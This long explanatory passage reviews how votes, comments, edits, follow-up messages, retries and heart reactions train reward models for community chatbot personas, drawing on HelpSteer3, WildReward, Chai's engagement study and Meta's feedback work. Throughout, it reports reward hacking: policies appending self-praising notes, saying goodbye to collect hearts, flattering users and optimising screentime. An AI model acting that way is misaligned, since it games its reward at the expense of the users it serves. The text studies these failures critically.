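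Member 088's labels are mostly negative although she voted for the reply. These are consistent because the vote compares two replies and the comment judges one of them. If the developers let the comment overrule the vote, they would teach the model to prefer a reply with a factual error. A vote and a comment do contradict each other when a member votes for A and writes "B is much better". He may have clicked the wrong button or mixed up the letters, and the developers can't tell which from his comment, so it is safest to ask him again or drop the pair. They should still count such cases, because a sudden cluster may mean that the website displayed the replies in the wrong order.

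### A rewritten reply

Instead of labeling the complaint, somebody can fix what it complains about. An editor reads Member 088's comment and changes Flint's reply to:

The Rowlatt Act of 1919 let the government of India detain people without trial. Dyer meant to kill. He told the official inquiry that he could perhaps have dispersed the crowd without firing, and that he wanted to make an impression on the rest of Punjab.

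The rewrite and the original form a preference pair, with the rewrite as the chosen reply, and the developers can use it to train a reward model or for DPO. The pair is unusually informative because the sentence about the Rowlatt Act is the same in both replies, so nearly everything that differs is something the member complained about.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of comments and edits that NVIDIA collected from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Three to five annotators commented on each reply, in two to ten sentences, and the researchers kept the three comments whose overall verdicts agreed most, because the outliers tended to be mistaken. A separate group of annotators then edited the replies. The researchers left out of this step replies that most annotators had called perfectly helpful, since there was nothing to fix, and those called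 not helpful, since an editor would have to start from scratch. The dataset contains comments on 81,642 replies and edits of 14,461.

They trained one model to write comments on replies and another to edit the replies in response. Adding both raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges replies to difficult prompts. The improvement was more modest when people judged the replies, in a test that used a different Llama model and a more elaborate version of the system. Annotators compared 44 pairs of replies. They preferred the new reply in 16 pairs and the old one in 7, and rated the other 21 about the same.

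Wang, Zeng and colleagues report that early in the project, editors often ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Those edits shortened the replies by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the comments lengthened them by about 33, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it. The researchers sent the work back and later used the bad edits as rejected examples. They also asked every editor to summarize the changes, and had a language model check which comments the summary covered.

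An editor who finds Flint too harsh could do the same damage less noticeably by softening the blunt "yes" while removing the lecture. The reward model would then learn to score blunt replies lower, even though Member 088 asked for more bluntness. The study group can catch this by showing her the original and the rewrite side by side and asking which she prefers.

A language model that does the editing may also copy a reply instead of correcting it. The first version of NVIDIA's editing model returned about 30% of replies unchanged, even when commenters had pointed out clear faults. Human editors keep most of the original text, so a model trained to imitate them can do fairly well by copying. A further round of reinforcement learning stopped the copying by using a reward model that scored good edits above both bad edits and unchanged copies.

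### A critique for a generative reward model

A generative reward model can write its judgment in words, either before the score or instead of it, so the developers can train it on comments with little editing. Given the prompt and Flint's reply, the model learns to produce a critique ("Accurate on the Act, but lectures the student and avoids the question about Dyer's intent"), followed by a score. Training works one word at a time, as in supervised fine-tuning. The trained model then critiques and scores replies that no member has seen.

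*Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that judges how well replies suit a particular user. It reads a question, a profile of the user and a reply, then writes suggestions for improvement and scores the reply from −5 to +5 for helpfulness, personalization and naturalness. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. A helpful reply that forces in irrelevant personal details might score 4, −2 and 1, for a reward of 1.4 − 0.8 + 0.25 = 0.85.

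The critique also helps train the policy. The policy writes several replies, receives a critique of each and revises each one. The reward model scores the originals and the revisions, and the policy learns from all of the originals and some of the revisions. This combines the critique with the rewriting described above, without an editor.

The comparison covers three ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter policy, each with six replies per prompt. The win rates are against GPT-4o's replies, with a statistical correction for length.

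| Training signal | Win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 51.8% | 995 |
| Generative reward model | 59.5% | 409 |
| Generative reward model, with revised replies | 64.1% | 447 |

The policy trained with the Bradley-Terry model learned to end its replies with a note saying that the answer took the user's background and habits into account, because the reward model scored such notes highly. On a standard test of picking the better reply, the generative reward model scored 80.6% and a Bradley-Terry model of similar size scored 78.7%, so a developer who looked only at these close results would not have predicted the problem.

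The experiment can't show whether the written critiques caused the difference, because GPT-4o-mini also gave the generative model separate scores for three qualities, which the Bradley-Terry model never received. Either the critiques or the extra scores could have made the reward harder to game. The experiment also contains no human comments, since GPT-4o-mini wrote all the critiques and GPT-4o supplied the quality scores behind the original preference pairs. A language model picked the winners too, although three human experts agreed with it about as often as they agreed with one another.

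Choosing the revised replies at random worked better than choosing those with the highest rewards, by 64.1% to 57.0% when half of the revisions were used for training. Zhu and colleagues think the policy needs to be trained on failed revisions as well as good ones, so Flint's developers should hesitate before discarding revisions that didn't work. They would also have to replace the user profile with a description of Flint, since Flint's values shouldn't vary by student.

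Critiques from a trained model tend to be vague. Wang, Zeng and colleagues found that many of their model's comments described a reply without suggesting any improvement, and an editor could act on only about two in a typical set of three. So they generated more comments and picked those with the most words like "however", "lack" and "but". Member 088's comment does quite well on this crude measure.

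### A short list of principles

One comment concerns one reply, but if dozens of members complain about lectures, the developers can reasonably write a rule. They group similar comments, turn each group into a rule such as "Prefer the reply that answers the question before it gives advice", and keep the rules that agree with the members' votes. A language model then judges new replies by these rules. Together, the rules form a constitution based on the community's feedback instead of one that developers write in advance.

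Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, showed that votes alone can yield such a list. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model looks at a pair of replies and the rater's choice, and proposes principles that might explain it.
2. An algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies every remaining principle to every pair, answering "first", "second" or "not relevant".
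5. The developers discard principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs or that don't help to predict the choices, and rank the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions.

Skipping the last two steps hurt performance more than any other change. This suggests that a language model's first guesses about why people chose something are of little use until someone tests them.

The researchers tried the method on human choices from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of fairly simple prompts. With 65 pairs to learn from, the list did not help GPT-4o predict the choices, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of them. When the researchers reversed every choice, labeling the rejected reply as preferred, GPT-4o matched 27% of the labels without a list and 66% with one. Recovered principles therefore seem most useful where a community's preferences differ from the model's, as may well be the case with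 bluntness in a history tutor.

Comments could improve on this because they provide reasons that the model would otherwise have to infer. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares a constitution grounded in people's stated reasons with one made by the method of Findeis and colleagues. Of 51 participants, 41 personally preferred the constitution based on reasons, and 43 thought it was better grounded morally, while two thought the opposite. But participants were judging the constitutions themselves, and a persona trained on the one they preferred may not give replies they prefer. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), which improves on the original method, found no clear gain on AlpacaEval from putting the recovered principles into a model's prompt.

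A list of principles also leaves open what to do when they conflict. Suppose one reply answers the question about Dyer but lectures, and another is friendly but evasive. Listing both as faults doesn't settle which reply is better. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, kept the principles fixed and compared a language model that weighed the whole list with a simple majority vote among the principles. The two agreed on only 73% of pairs. Votes cast by different language models also agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% for votes from the same model. So if the study group switches to another judge model, it in effect changes Flint's constitution, even if the text stays the same.

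Prolific commenters can dominate a pooled list of complaints, just as heavy voters can dominate the votes. If four members who hate being lectured write 240 of the group's 600 comments, a language model that summarizes the comments will probably rank lecturing as the top complaint. The developers can avoid this by counting the members who raise each complaint rather than the comments, though this still leaves out members who never comment. The group could at least find complaints it has never heard in public datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment, which include raters' written reasons.

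### The user's next message

Most members will never fill in a comment box, but many keep talking to Flint. After the Amritsar reply, a member might type, "That's not what I asked. Did he mean to kill them?" The member is making the same complaint about dodging without being asked for feedback.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model entirely on reactions like this. They took conversations from WildChat, a large public collection of chats between people and language models, and had the language model gpt-oss-120b use each user's next message to rate their satisfaction with the previous reply on a five-level scale.

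| Level | What a member might write to Flint next | Value in training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "Useless. You didn't answer me." | 1 |
| Error correction | "You've mixed up the dates." | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "What caused the Boer War?" | Left out |
| Positive engagement | "Interesting! So did Parliament punish him?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, that clears it up." | 4 |

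The reward model scores each reply individually, so it doesn't need pairs. It estimates the probabilities that the user's reaction will be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3, then adds 1 to their sum. If the estimates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is 2.5. Because every reply is scored on the same scale, developers can compare answers to different questions, which Bradley-Terry scores don't allow.

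Few messages contain a clear reaction to the previous reply. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% expressed no view, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. To find more positive examples, Peng and colleagues relabeled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a message with positive feedback within two turns of it. This added about 12,000 examples, and the final dataset had 186,000. Researchers call these pseudo-labels because they are inferred from what users did, not from judgments users stated. Peng and colleagues checked 20 cases by hand, and the assumption behind the labels held in 18.

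The larger version of the resulting model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.0 on RewardBench, below the 95.1 of the best conventional model in the comparison, but it led on a harder test that pairs correct answers with more stylish wrong ones, scoring 69.7 against 62.8 for the runner-up. Using it to pick training pairs for another language model raised that model's average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, while using a conventional reward model raised it to 60.4. The researchers also found that, for the same amount of data, messages from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. This is a good reason for Flint's developers to prefer one reaction from each of 200 members to 200 reactions from a single member.

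Users also often complain when a model properly refuses a dangerous request, and the complaint counts against the refusal. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for such cases, and it corrected about 572 of 186,000 labels. With the smaller version of the reward model, the corrections raised accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on prompts that call for a refusal, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless prompts, where the model should prefer a helpful answer. A similar drop on harmless prompts could easily affect a history tutor. A question about a massacre is harmless but sounds violent, and a reward model that scores refusals higher than before may also give high scores to the kind of evasive reply that Member 088 complained about.

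The labeling model can also substitute its own judgment for the user's. Peng and colleagues instructed gpt-oss-120b to rely on strong evidence in the user's message. But when the message is unclear, the instructions also allow the model to assess the reply itself and record positive engagement if it seems excellent or rejection if it seems poor. A label made this way contains no information about the user. If gpt-oss-120b favors vagueness about atrocities, it could label a member's "OK, next question" as praise for Flint's evasion.

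When the researchers built a test set of 948 reactions, they removed complaints that seemed to reflect personal preference, treating them as noise because they wanted to measure general quality. This is also a problem for a persona, because a preference such as "Stop lecturing me" is the kind of thing Flint's founders most want to know. The pipeline also drops trivial questions such as "Who are you?", where a persona's answer matters more than most. A community that borrows this method should keep both the complaints and the questions, and should have two or three members label a few hundred messages by hand to see where the labeling model disagrees with them.

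### Votes with and without the text

A human reader learns more from a vote with a comment than from a vote alone. Few studies have directly tested whether a model trained on the comments also makes better judgments, and their results are mixed.

| What the researchers varied | Measure | With text | Without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons when training a judge of pairs (*HelpSteer2-Preference*) | RewardBench | 88.1 | 90.0 |
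| Comments when training an editor (*HelpSteer3*) | Arena Hard, difficult prompts | 86.4 | 84.5 |
| The same | AlpacaEval, easy prompts | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| A reward for covering users' criteria (*P-GenRM*) | Accuracy on PRISM | 63.8% | 62.7% |
| Users' stated wishes in a judge's prompt (*P-GenRM*) | Accuracy on PRISM | 64.2% | 62.4% |

The first row comes closest to the claim. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one version of a model to write out the annotators' reasons before naming the better reply, and another to name only the better reply. The version without reasons did better overall, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs did better still, scoring 91.5. The researchers suspect that a model learns why one reply is better more effectively on its own than by following human explanations.

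Adding reasons lowered accuracy mostly in math and coding, where it was 84.9 with reasons and 90.9 without. Reasons raised accuracy from 80.0 to 82.2 in the category that tests whether the model can tell a great conversational reply from a good one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues say this category is the closest match to their data, and it is also the closest to what Flint's developers need. The researchers had only 6,766 pairs for training, and warn that more data or more structured comments could change the result. A model trained on up to three reasons per pair scored 88.1, compared with 86.1 for a model trained on one.

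In the editing experiment, comments helped on hard prompts but not on easy ones. Without comments, the editor made replies to hard prompts slightly worse (84.5, against 85.0 unedited). The uncertainty ranges overlap in each of these comparisons, so the pattern is suggestive at best. It is still plausible, because an editor can tidy up an answer to a simple question without help but may not notice that a reply about Amritsar has skipped half of the question.

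In *P-GenRM*, the model lists what a particular user cares about before it scores any replies. Part of its training reward depends on how well the list covers the user's criteria, some stated and some synthetic. That added about one percentage point. In a separate trial without training, telling a judge model how users wanted an AI to behave added about two. Both gains are small, and both come from general statements of what people want, which may be easier to use than remarks about a single reply.

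On this evidence, Flint's developers would be wrong to replace votes with comments when they train the scorer. Comments seem more useful for deciding what to change in a reply and for showing the founders which faults voters are marking down.

### Reasons made up after the choice

Member 088 voted before she wrote her explanation. Her comment would read the same whether she knew exactly why she chose the reply or reacted quickly and then looked for something sensible to write.

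Raters' comments may not give the real reasons for their votes. Findeis and colleagues tested for possible hidden biases in about 13,000 human choices. In PRISM, the reply that a language model identified as overly long won 57.7% of the time, and replies with a numbered list won 71.6% of the comparisons where the list made a difference. They also cite earlier research in which raters favored assertive replies over truthful ones. Hardly anyone would write that they chose a reply because it was too long or sounded sure of itself. A rater influenced by length is more likely to write that the reply was thorough, and may sincerely believe it.

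Principles recovered from the votes don't show the voters' true reasons either. Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles only correlate with the choices, and that several lists of principles might fit the same data equally well. For example, a principle favoring long replies might fit the votes even if people chose those replies because they were more complete.

An experiment can separate these explanations. The developers take 50 of Flint's replies that contain a lecture, delete only the lecture, and ask members to choose between the two versions without saying what has changed. If members who have complained about lectures pick the shorter version 82% of the time and everyone else picks it 55% of the time, the lectures were a real reason for disliking the replies, but mostly for the members who complained. The founders then have to decide whether Flint should change for all 200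 members. If both groups pick the shorter version 55% of the time, the complainers probably disliked something else about those replies, and training Flint to stop lecturing won't satisfy them.

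## Chai: star ratings, retries and conversation length as labels

Peng and colleagues labeled each reply by having a language model read the user's next message, but most of those messages expressed no view. In 2023, the companion app Chai had tried a cruder method, which counted any further message from the user in the reply's favor, regardless of what it said.

Chai's users create characters, including friends, mentors and figures from fiction, by writing a prompt and choosing a name and a picture. Other users then talk to them. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes experiments in which a single policy wrote every character's replies. The researchers trained reward models on what users did after each reply. The models are tiny by today's standards, but the researchers tested several kinds of label on live users and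 found that they had quite different effects.

### Three rules for a good reply

Each rule marks a reply as good (1) or bad (0).

The conversation-length rule labels the last K replies of a conversation as bad and all the earlier ones as good. If a conversation has ten replies and K is 2, the first eight are labelled good because the user sent at least two more messages after each of them.

The retry rule labels a reply bad if the user pressed the button to request a new one, and good otherwise.

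For the star-rating label, the app asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and a reply counts as good if it gets at least a chosen number of stars. Irvine and colleagues call all three kinds of label pseudo-labels, although a star rating is the user's explicit judgment of the reply.

Chai Research, the company's blog, gives the volume of each signal at a time when the app was serving 70 million replies a day.

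| Signal | How often | Signals per day |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | 20% of replies | 14 million |
| End of conversation | About once every 11 replies | 6 million |
| Edit by the user | 3% of replies | 2.1 million |
| Star rating | 1% of replies | 700,000 |

Irvine and colleagues found that 84.3% of star ratings were four stars and only 4.7% were one or two. If the same held for the 700,000 daily ratings, the company would get about 33,000 low ratings a day, compared with 14 million retries. The retry rule also gets labels from users who press nothing, because it counts every reply they leave alone as good.

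Volume was one reason for preferring inferred labels. The blog also calls manual annotation costly, inaccurate and biased, since it is harder to judge how engaging a reply is than how accurate or helpful it is. That objection applies much more to hired annotators than to users rating their own conversations.

Labels inferred from whether a user sends another message also contain errors. The last reply is labelled bad even when the user left to eat dinner, or when a non-paying user reached the app's limit of 70 messages a day. The study's chart of conversation lengths has a spike at exactly 70. A complaint such as "That's not what I asked" counts as approval of the previous reply because it is another message.

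### How the tests worked

The training rows came from 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply. Each row recorded how many more messages the user sent, whether they asked for a new reply, and any star rating they gave.

The main reward models were versions of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They were trained on labels for single replies, as with Flint's thumbs up and down, rather than on preference pairs. Each model predicts the probability p that a reply's label is good. The standard loss is −log p for a good label and −log(1 − p) for a bad one.

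A model trained this way also learns patterns that have nothing to do with the reply, such as that a user who has already sent two hundred messages in one night will probably send another. This doesn't matter much for best-of-N, because all the candidates answer the same user at the same point in the same conversation.

The policy was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned it on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. Most of the tests used best-of-4.

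For each test, the researchers randomly assigned some users to the chatbot with the reward model and others to the same chatbot without it. They measured mean conversation length over at least twelve hours. If a reward model beat the previous best on length, they ran a slower test of retention, the share of new users still using the app on day 30, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. They reported only relative changes, so a 30% gain in retention could mean a rise from 10% of new users to 13%.

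The averages leave out every conversation of more than 100 messages. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on the app lasted ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% lasted more than 500 and 0.1% more than 5,000. A few very long conversations can greatly change the average, so the cutoff makes statistical sense, but it also excludes the people whose heavy use would be most worrying from the length results.

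The training data, by contrast, probably favors long conversations, because each reply gets its own row. A conversation of 500 messages supplies about fifty times as many rows as a conversation of ten. At that day's proportions, the longest 1.2% of conversations contain more messages than the shortest half combined. Unless the researchers capped the rows from each conversation, which they don't mention doing, the reward model learned mostly from people who talk to chatbots a lot.

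### Longer conversations and returning users

With the conversation rule, each tenfold increase in data between 62,000 and 24 million rows added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. At 24 million rows, conversations were about 50% longer than without a reward model. Roughly 14 percentage points of that gain came from letting the model read the last 256 tokens (word fragments) instead of the last three exchanges. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points.

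According to the study's abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the experiments the paper describes is 54%. About 17 percentage points of that gain came from switching to Pygmalion, a different fine-tuned version of GPT-J.

The most informative experiment ran for thirty days and compared reward models trained on different labels, each against no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
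|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the combined label's lead over the retry label could be chance. The gap between the first two rows is less likely to be. The label that produced the longest conversations brought back the fewest users. Irvine and colleagues had adopted conversation length as a convenient substitute for retention, but here it would have led them to choose the wrong label.

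Star ratings were less effective at lengthening conversations. A model trained to predict two or more stars lengthened them by 8.7%, three or more by 9.8%, and four stars by only 1.2%, with margins of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones. The results fit that conclusion fairly well, since only 1.6% of ratings are below two stars, yet these strong complaints were more useful than a much larger number of mild ones.

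The study reports no retention results for the star models. They did worse on conversation length, which the conversation-length label is practically designed to increase. The retry label also did badly on length, yet its retention gain was twice that of the conversation-length label. Star ratings might have done the same, so the experiment doesn't show that what users say about a reply is a worse guide to retention than what they do next.

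Conversation length also depends on things other than what a reply says. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6%. With best-of-N, choosing from sixteen replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but the researchers kept to four in later tests because of the cost and the delay.

### One reward model for every character

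In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, a podcast interview from early 2025, Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, recalls that nobody wanted his early bots for news or recipes. The first bot that people used for any length of time was a therapist his sister had made. Later, when users could make their own characters, a category of playground bullies appeared, which he says he would never have guessed.

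In the study, the same reward model scored replies from both the therapist and the bully. Its input included the recent conversation, so it could distinguish the two characters to some extent, and it may have learned that sympathy keeps users talking to the therapist and insults keep them talking to the bully. For both characters, though, a reply counted as good if the user answered it, or at least didn't replace it.

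Conversation length is a poor target for a character whose job is sometimes to end the conversation. Suppose a user tells the therapist at two in the morning that she can't stop scrolling. "Put the phone down and try to sleep" is decent advice, but if she takes it, the conversation-length rule marks the reply as bad. "Tell me what's on your mind" is more likely to get an answer. The study contains no such example, but its labels would treat one this way.

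Moss, the gardening forum's persona, would have the same problem. A member who learns how to check her fig tree leaves the chat to scratch the bark, so the useful reply gets a 0. The retry rule can also mislabel replies, because a member who hears that her tree is dead can keep retrying until Moss is more encouraging. Moss's founders could not fix this by using Chai's reward model and adding a description of Moss to the prompt, because the model has learned what keeps Chai's users talking, and no rater judged whether a reply was true to a character's values.

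Beauchamp defends a single target by arguing that people's tastes are closely correlated. One person might give a joke ten out of ten and another seven, but few people love what others find boring, so he thinks optimizing for everyone at once works very well. This seems plausible for entertainment, but the argument is weaker for a persona like Flint, the blunt history tutor, whose founders want particular values whether or not they are popular. Beauchamp also says he could make any language model 20% funnier just by training it to swear, and asks whether such gains are real or superficial.

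### What Chai has built since

According to Chai AI's timeline, best-of-4 went live in March 2023. Two months later the company used reinforcement learning to change the policy itself, aiming to make users less likely to end a session. Over-optimization is a greater risk with this method than when a reward model only picks from four replies. Chai introduced DPO in March 2024 and reported a 20% gain in engagement. By September 2024 the reward model had 13 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the policy in the 2023 study. In November 2025 the company said its research on larger models aimed to increase "user revenue and screentime", and it credited an upgrade the following month with raising both by 25%. These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't explain in the timeline how it measured them.

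Chai also began mixing models. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), the company's paper on the technique, again measures quality by retention and engagement. In the simplest version Beauchamp describes, a clever model and a funny one each answer half of a user's messages, chosen at random, so one character can have two policies in the same conversation. This may well be more entertaining, but it is an odd way to build a persona whose values are supposed to stay the same.

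Chai returned to stated judgments to rank models that outside developers submit. Users choose between replies from two of these models, without stars or retries. Beauchamp says about 5,000 replies are enough for an accurate ranking, and that the company can now evaluate a model in about three hours instead of waiting thirty days to measure retention. It is doubtful that such votes predict retention elsewhere. In an undated post on testing chat models, Kaon reports that the models people preferred in comparisons of single replies often did no better than average at keeping users. Rewards that included whether users continued and came back did better.

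### Whether staying means approving

Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. Beauchamp makes a stronger claim, that "you can't cheat consumers". He argues that switching to another app is easy, so people who spend 90 minutes in a session must be getting something they value. He adds that users with depression or eating disorders have told the company that the AI helps them.

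This argument has some merit. Coming back on day 30 takes more commitment than tapping a star, and a user can't do it just to be polite. A trick that works once is also unlikely to keep users coming back for a month. The retry experiment gives some support, since the model that avoided replies people rejected retained more users than the model that only kept them typing.

People also return to things they wish they used less. Beauchamp acknowledges this in the same interview when he describes watching TikTok, getting a small thrill from each video, and realizing that he has wasted 40 minutes. He thinks AI companions are different because users take part instead of only consuming. That may be true, but retention can't show it, because TikTok's retention would look excellent too. A lonely user who returns every night adds the same amount to the day-30 figure whether she returns because a character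 comforts her or because it begs her not to leave. Flattery could also raise the figure, and Beauchamp remembers noticing early on that users loved compliments from the AI.

To tell these cases apart, a company would have to ask users what they think of the time they spent, ideally some weeks later and including those who quit. The 2023 study included no such survey, so although its 30% gain in retention is good evidence that more users came back, it provides very little evidence about whether they were glad they did.

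Regulators have started to treat the difference as important. Cuthbertson reports in *Apple removes AI chatbot after inappropriate messages to children* that in July 2026 the Chinese authorities told domestic companion apps to guard against psychological dependence and addiction. Users who had grown attached to their characters protested strongly. Their protests show that they valued the characters, but also that they had formed the kind of strong attachment that worried the authorities.

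Chai now talks about more than engagement. In March 2026, Chai AI (2026) announced classifiers that detect signs of suicide and self-harm, and in July Beauchamp said the company's safety system should protect users' long-term wellbeing as well as delight them. Between those two statements, Chai AI's *Post Training to Achieve SOTA MoE* (2026) presented the company's latest model and announced its improvement as a 4% gain in day-30 retention.

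## Meta's AI characters: reward models from reactions and thumbs

Like Chai, Meta has trained reward models on signals that users left while chatting. Two reports by Meta researchers describe the results in more detail than Chai did. The first covers Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and the second covers the characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Both include a case in which training raised the reward model's scores but made the policy worse.

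### Predicting a heart

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicts these hearts. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts after comparing how well different reactions predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. Hearts had the strongest positive link, thumbs up a weaker one, and thumbs down a negative one. These links are only correlations. People who already like the assistant probably give more hearts and come back more often.

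The training data consisted of a million replies, each with up to ten earlier turns of conversation and a label of 1 (heart) or 0 (no heart). A random sample of that size would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers oversampled hearted replies until there were 100,000 of them. Oversampling inflates the predicted probabilities but shouldn't much affect which replies score higher.

Single labels like these omit the direct comparison that a preference pair provides. To measure the effect, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of pairs from Anthropic, discarded one reply from each pair, and labeled the other 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at choosing between two replies than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples. This result may not apply to a community's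 reaction data, even when there is plenty of it, because a 0 in the experiment meant that a rater had preferred the other reply, while a missing heart usually means that the user didn't bother to react.

The finished model scored a reply with a heart above a reply without one 85% of the time. Its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that ten versions of the assistant received in live tests. That makes it useful for checking a new version before release, but none of those ten versions had been trained to raise the score. The model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

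### Adding hearts to helpfulness and safety

Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with three reward models. One predicted hearts, one predicted hired annotators' judgments of helpfulness, and one penalized unsafe replies. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and the weight on hearts varied. The policy generated four replies to each prompt and was trained on the best one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Each version received at least a million prompts from real users.

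| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The largest gain is the 28% in the paper's abstract. It is statistically significant, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but it amounts to 280 extra hearts per million replies. The gain at the lower weight could be from 1% to 19%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The researchers don't report whether more users came back.

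The loss of helpfulness at the highest weight is reported as 16%, but only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful, not their ratios. The difference of 0.25 suggests that annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts in roughly 56% of comparisons.

### Learning to say goodbye

People often give a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one, so the policy learned to say goodbye. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish four times and then "ok", and the version that weighted hearts most heavily answered all five messages with a farewell. Another user sent a greeting and received the reply "It was nice chatting with you." Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

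Chai's conversation-length rule had the opposite bias because it labeled a conversation's last replies as bad. Both labels partly measure where a reply falls in the conversation, and a policy can exploit that without improving its replies.

The helpfulness and safety rewards didn't stop the goodbyes. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model apparently never scored the replies that the heart model was rewarding. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two rewards together.

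An example with Moss, the gardening persona, shows the difference. A member says her roses have black spots. Reply A tells her to remove the infected leaves, and scores 1.2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for hearts. Reply B is "Oh no! Sending love to your roses. Bye!", and scores 0.2 and 3.0. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, B wins by 1.04 to 0.99. If the heart weight is cut to 0.1 and the helpfulness weight stays the same, A wins by 0.89 to 0.44, but a reply like B could still win with a high enough hearts score. If replies must score at least 1.0 for helpfulness before hearts count, B can't win however many hearts it would get. The researchers left this rule for future work, so its benefit is untested.

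### Fifteen rounds of training

*CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of the policy behind Meta's user-made characters, all built on Llama 3.1 70B. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight by April 2025. As at Chai, one policy plays every character, but Meta's reward models also read the character's written description. Each version went through the same loop:

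1. Sample recent conversations, removing private or unsafe material and near-duplicates. At least 10% of the samples are first turns, and no character supplies more than 3%.
2. Have trained annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.
3. Train the reward models on the enlarged dataset.
4. Have a model write several replies to each sampled prompt, and keep the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold. This is called rejection sampling, and it uses best-of-N to make training data.
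5. Fine-tune Llama on those replies and other data, then use DPO on a small set of pairs for urgent fixes to safety and style.
6. Run reinforcement learning on recent prompts, using a preference model's score.
7. Check the result offline, then compare it with the current version on randomly assigned users for seven days.

The new version's conversations supply data for the next round. The 3% cap keeps the most popular characters from dominating training.

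### What annotators and users supplied

Meta trained two kinds of reward model for its characters. Preference models learn from annotators' choices between replies. One version scores each reply separately and guides reinforcement learning, while another evaluates both replies together and provides a second check in testing. User-signal models, most of them much smaller, predict whether a user will take a specific action after a reply, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes, reacting with a heart or a thumb, or writing feedback.

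Only the reward models for continuing and thumbs up were reliable enough to use, and Meta used them only to help rank candidates in rejection sampling. The researchers judged user signals unfit to drive reinforcement learning because ratings on clarifying questions were missing and because users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The researchers connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

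The other two problems come from the conversation itself. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies by type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image requests, so a model can predict reactions by recognizing the type. It can also rely on how satisfied the user seemed a few messages earlier. Neither shortcut helps it choose between two replies to the same message.

Annotators' choices were noisy too. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair, and researchers tested a reward model before and after training on such pairs. When one randomly chosen annotator supplied each test label, training raised accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2%. On test pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. This training used single, sometimes conflicting labels, and training only on unanimous labels did no better. The result supports the suggested plan for Flint, the history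 tutor, to collect one vote on most training pairs and save repeated votes for the test.

### Staying in character

An engaging reply can still be wrong for the character, so Meta ran a separate task to measure fidelity. Annotators saw the character's traits and instructions highlighted and mildly challenged the character to see whether it would follow them. They tagged replies that broke the description and wrote a better one if both options failed.

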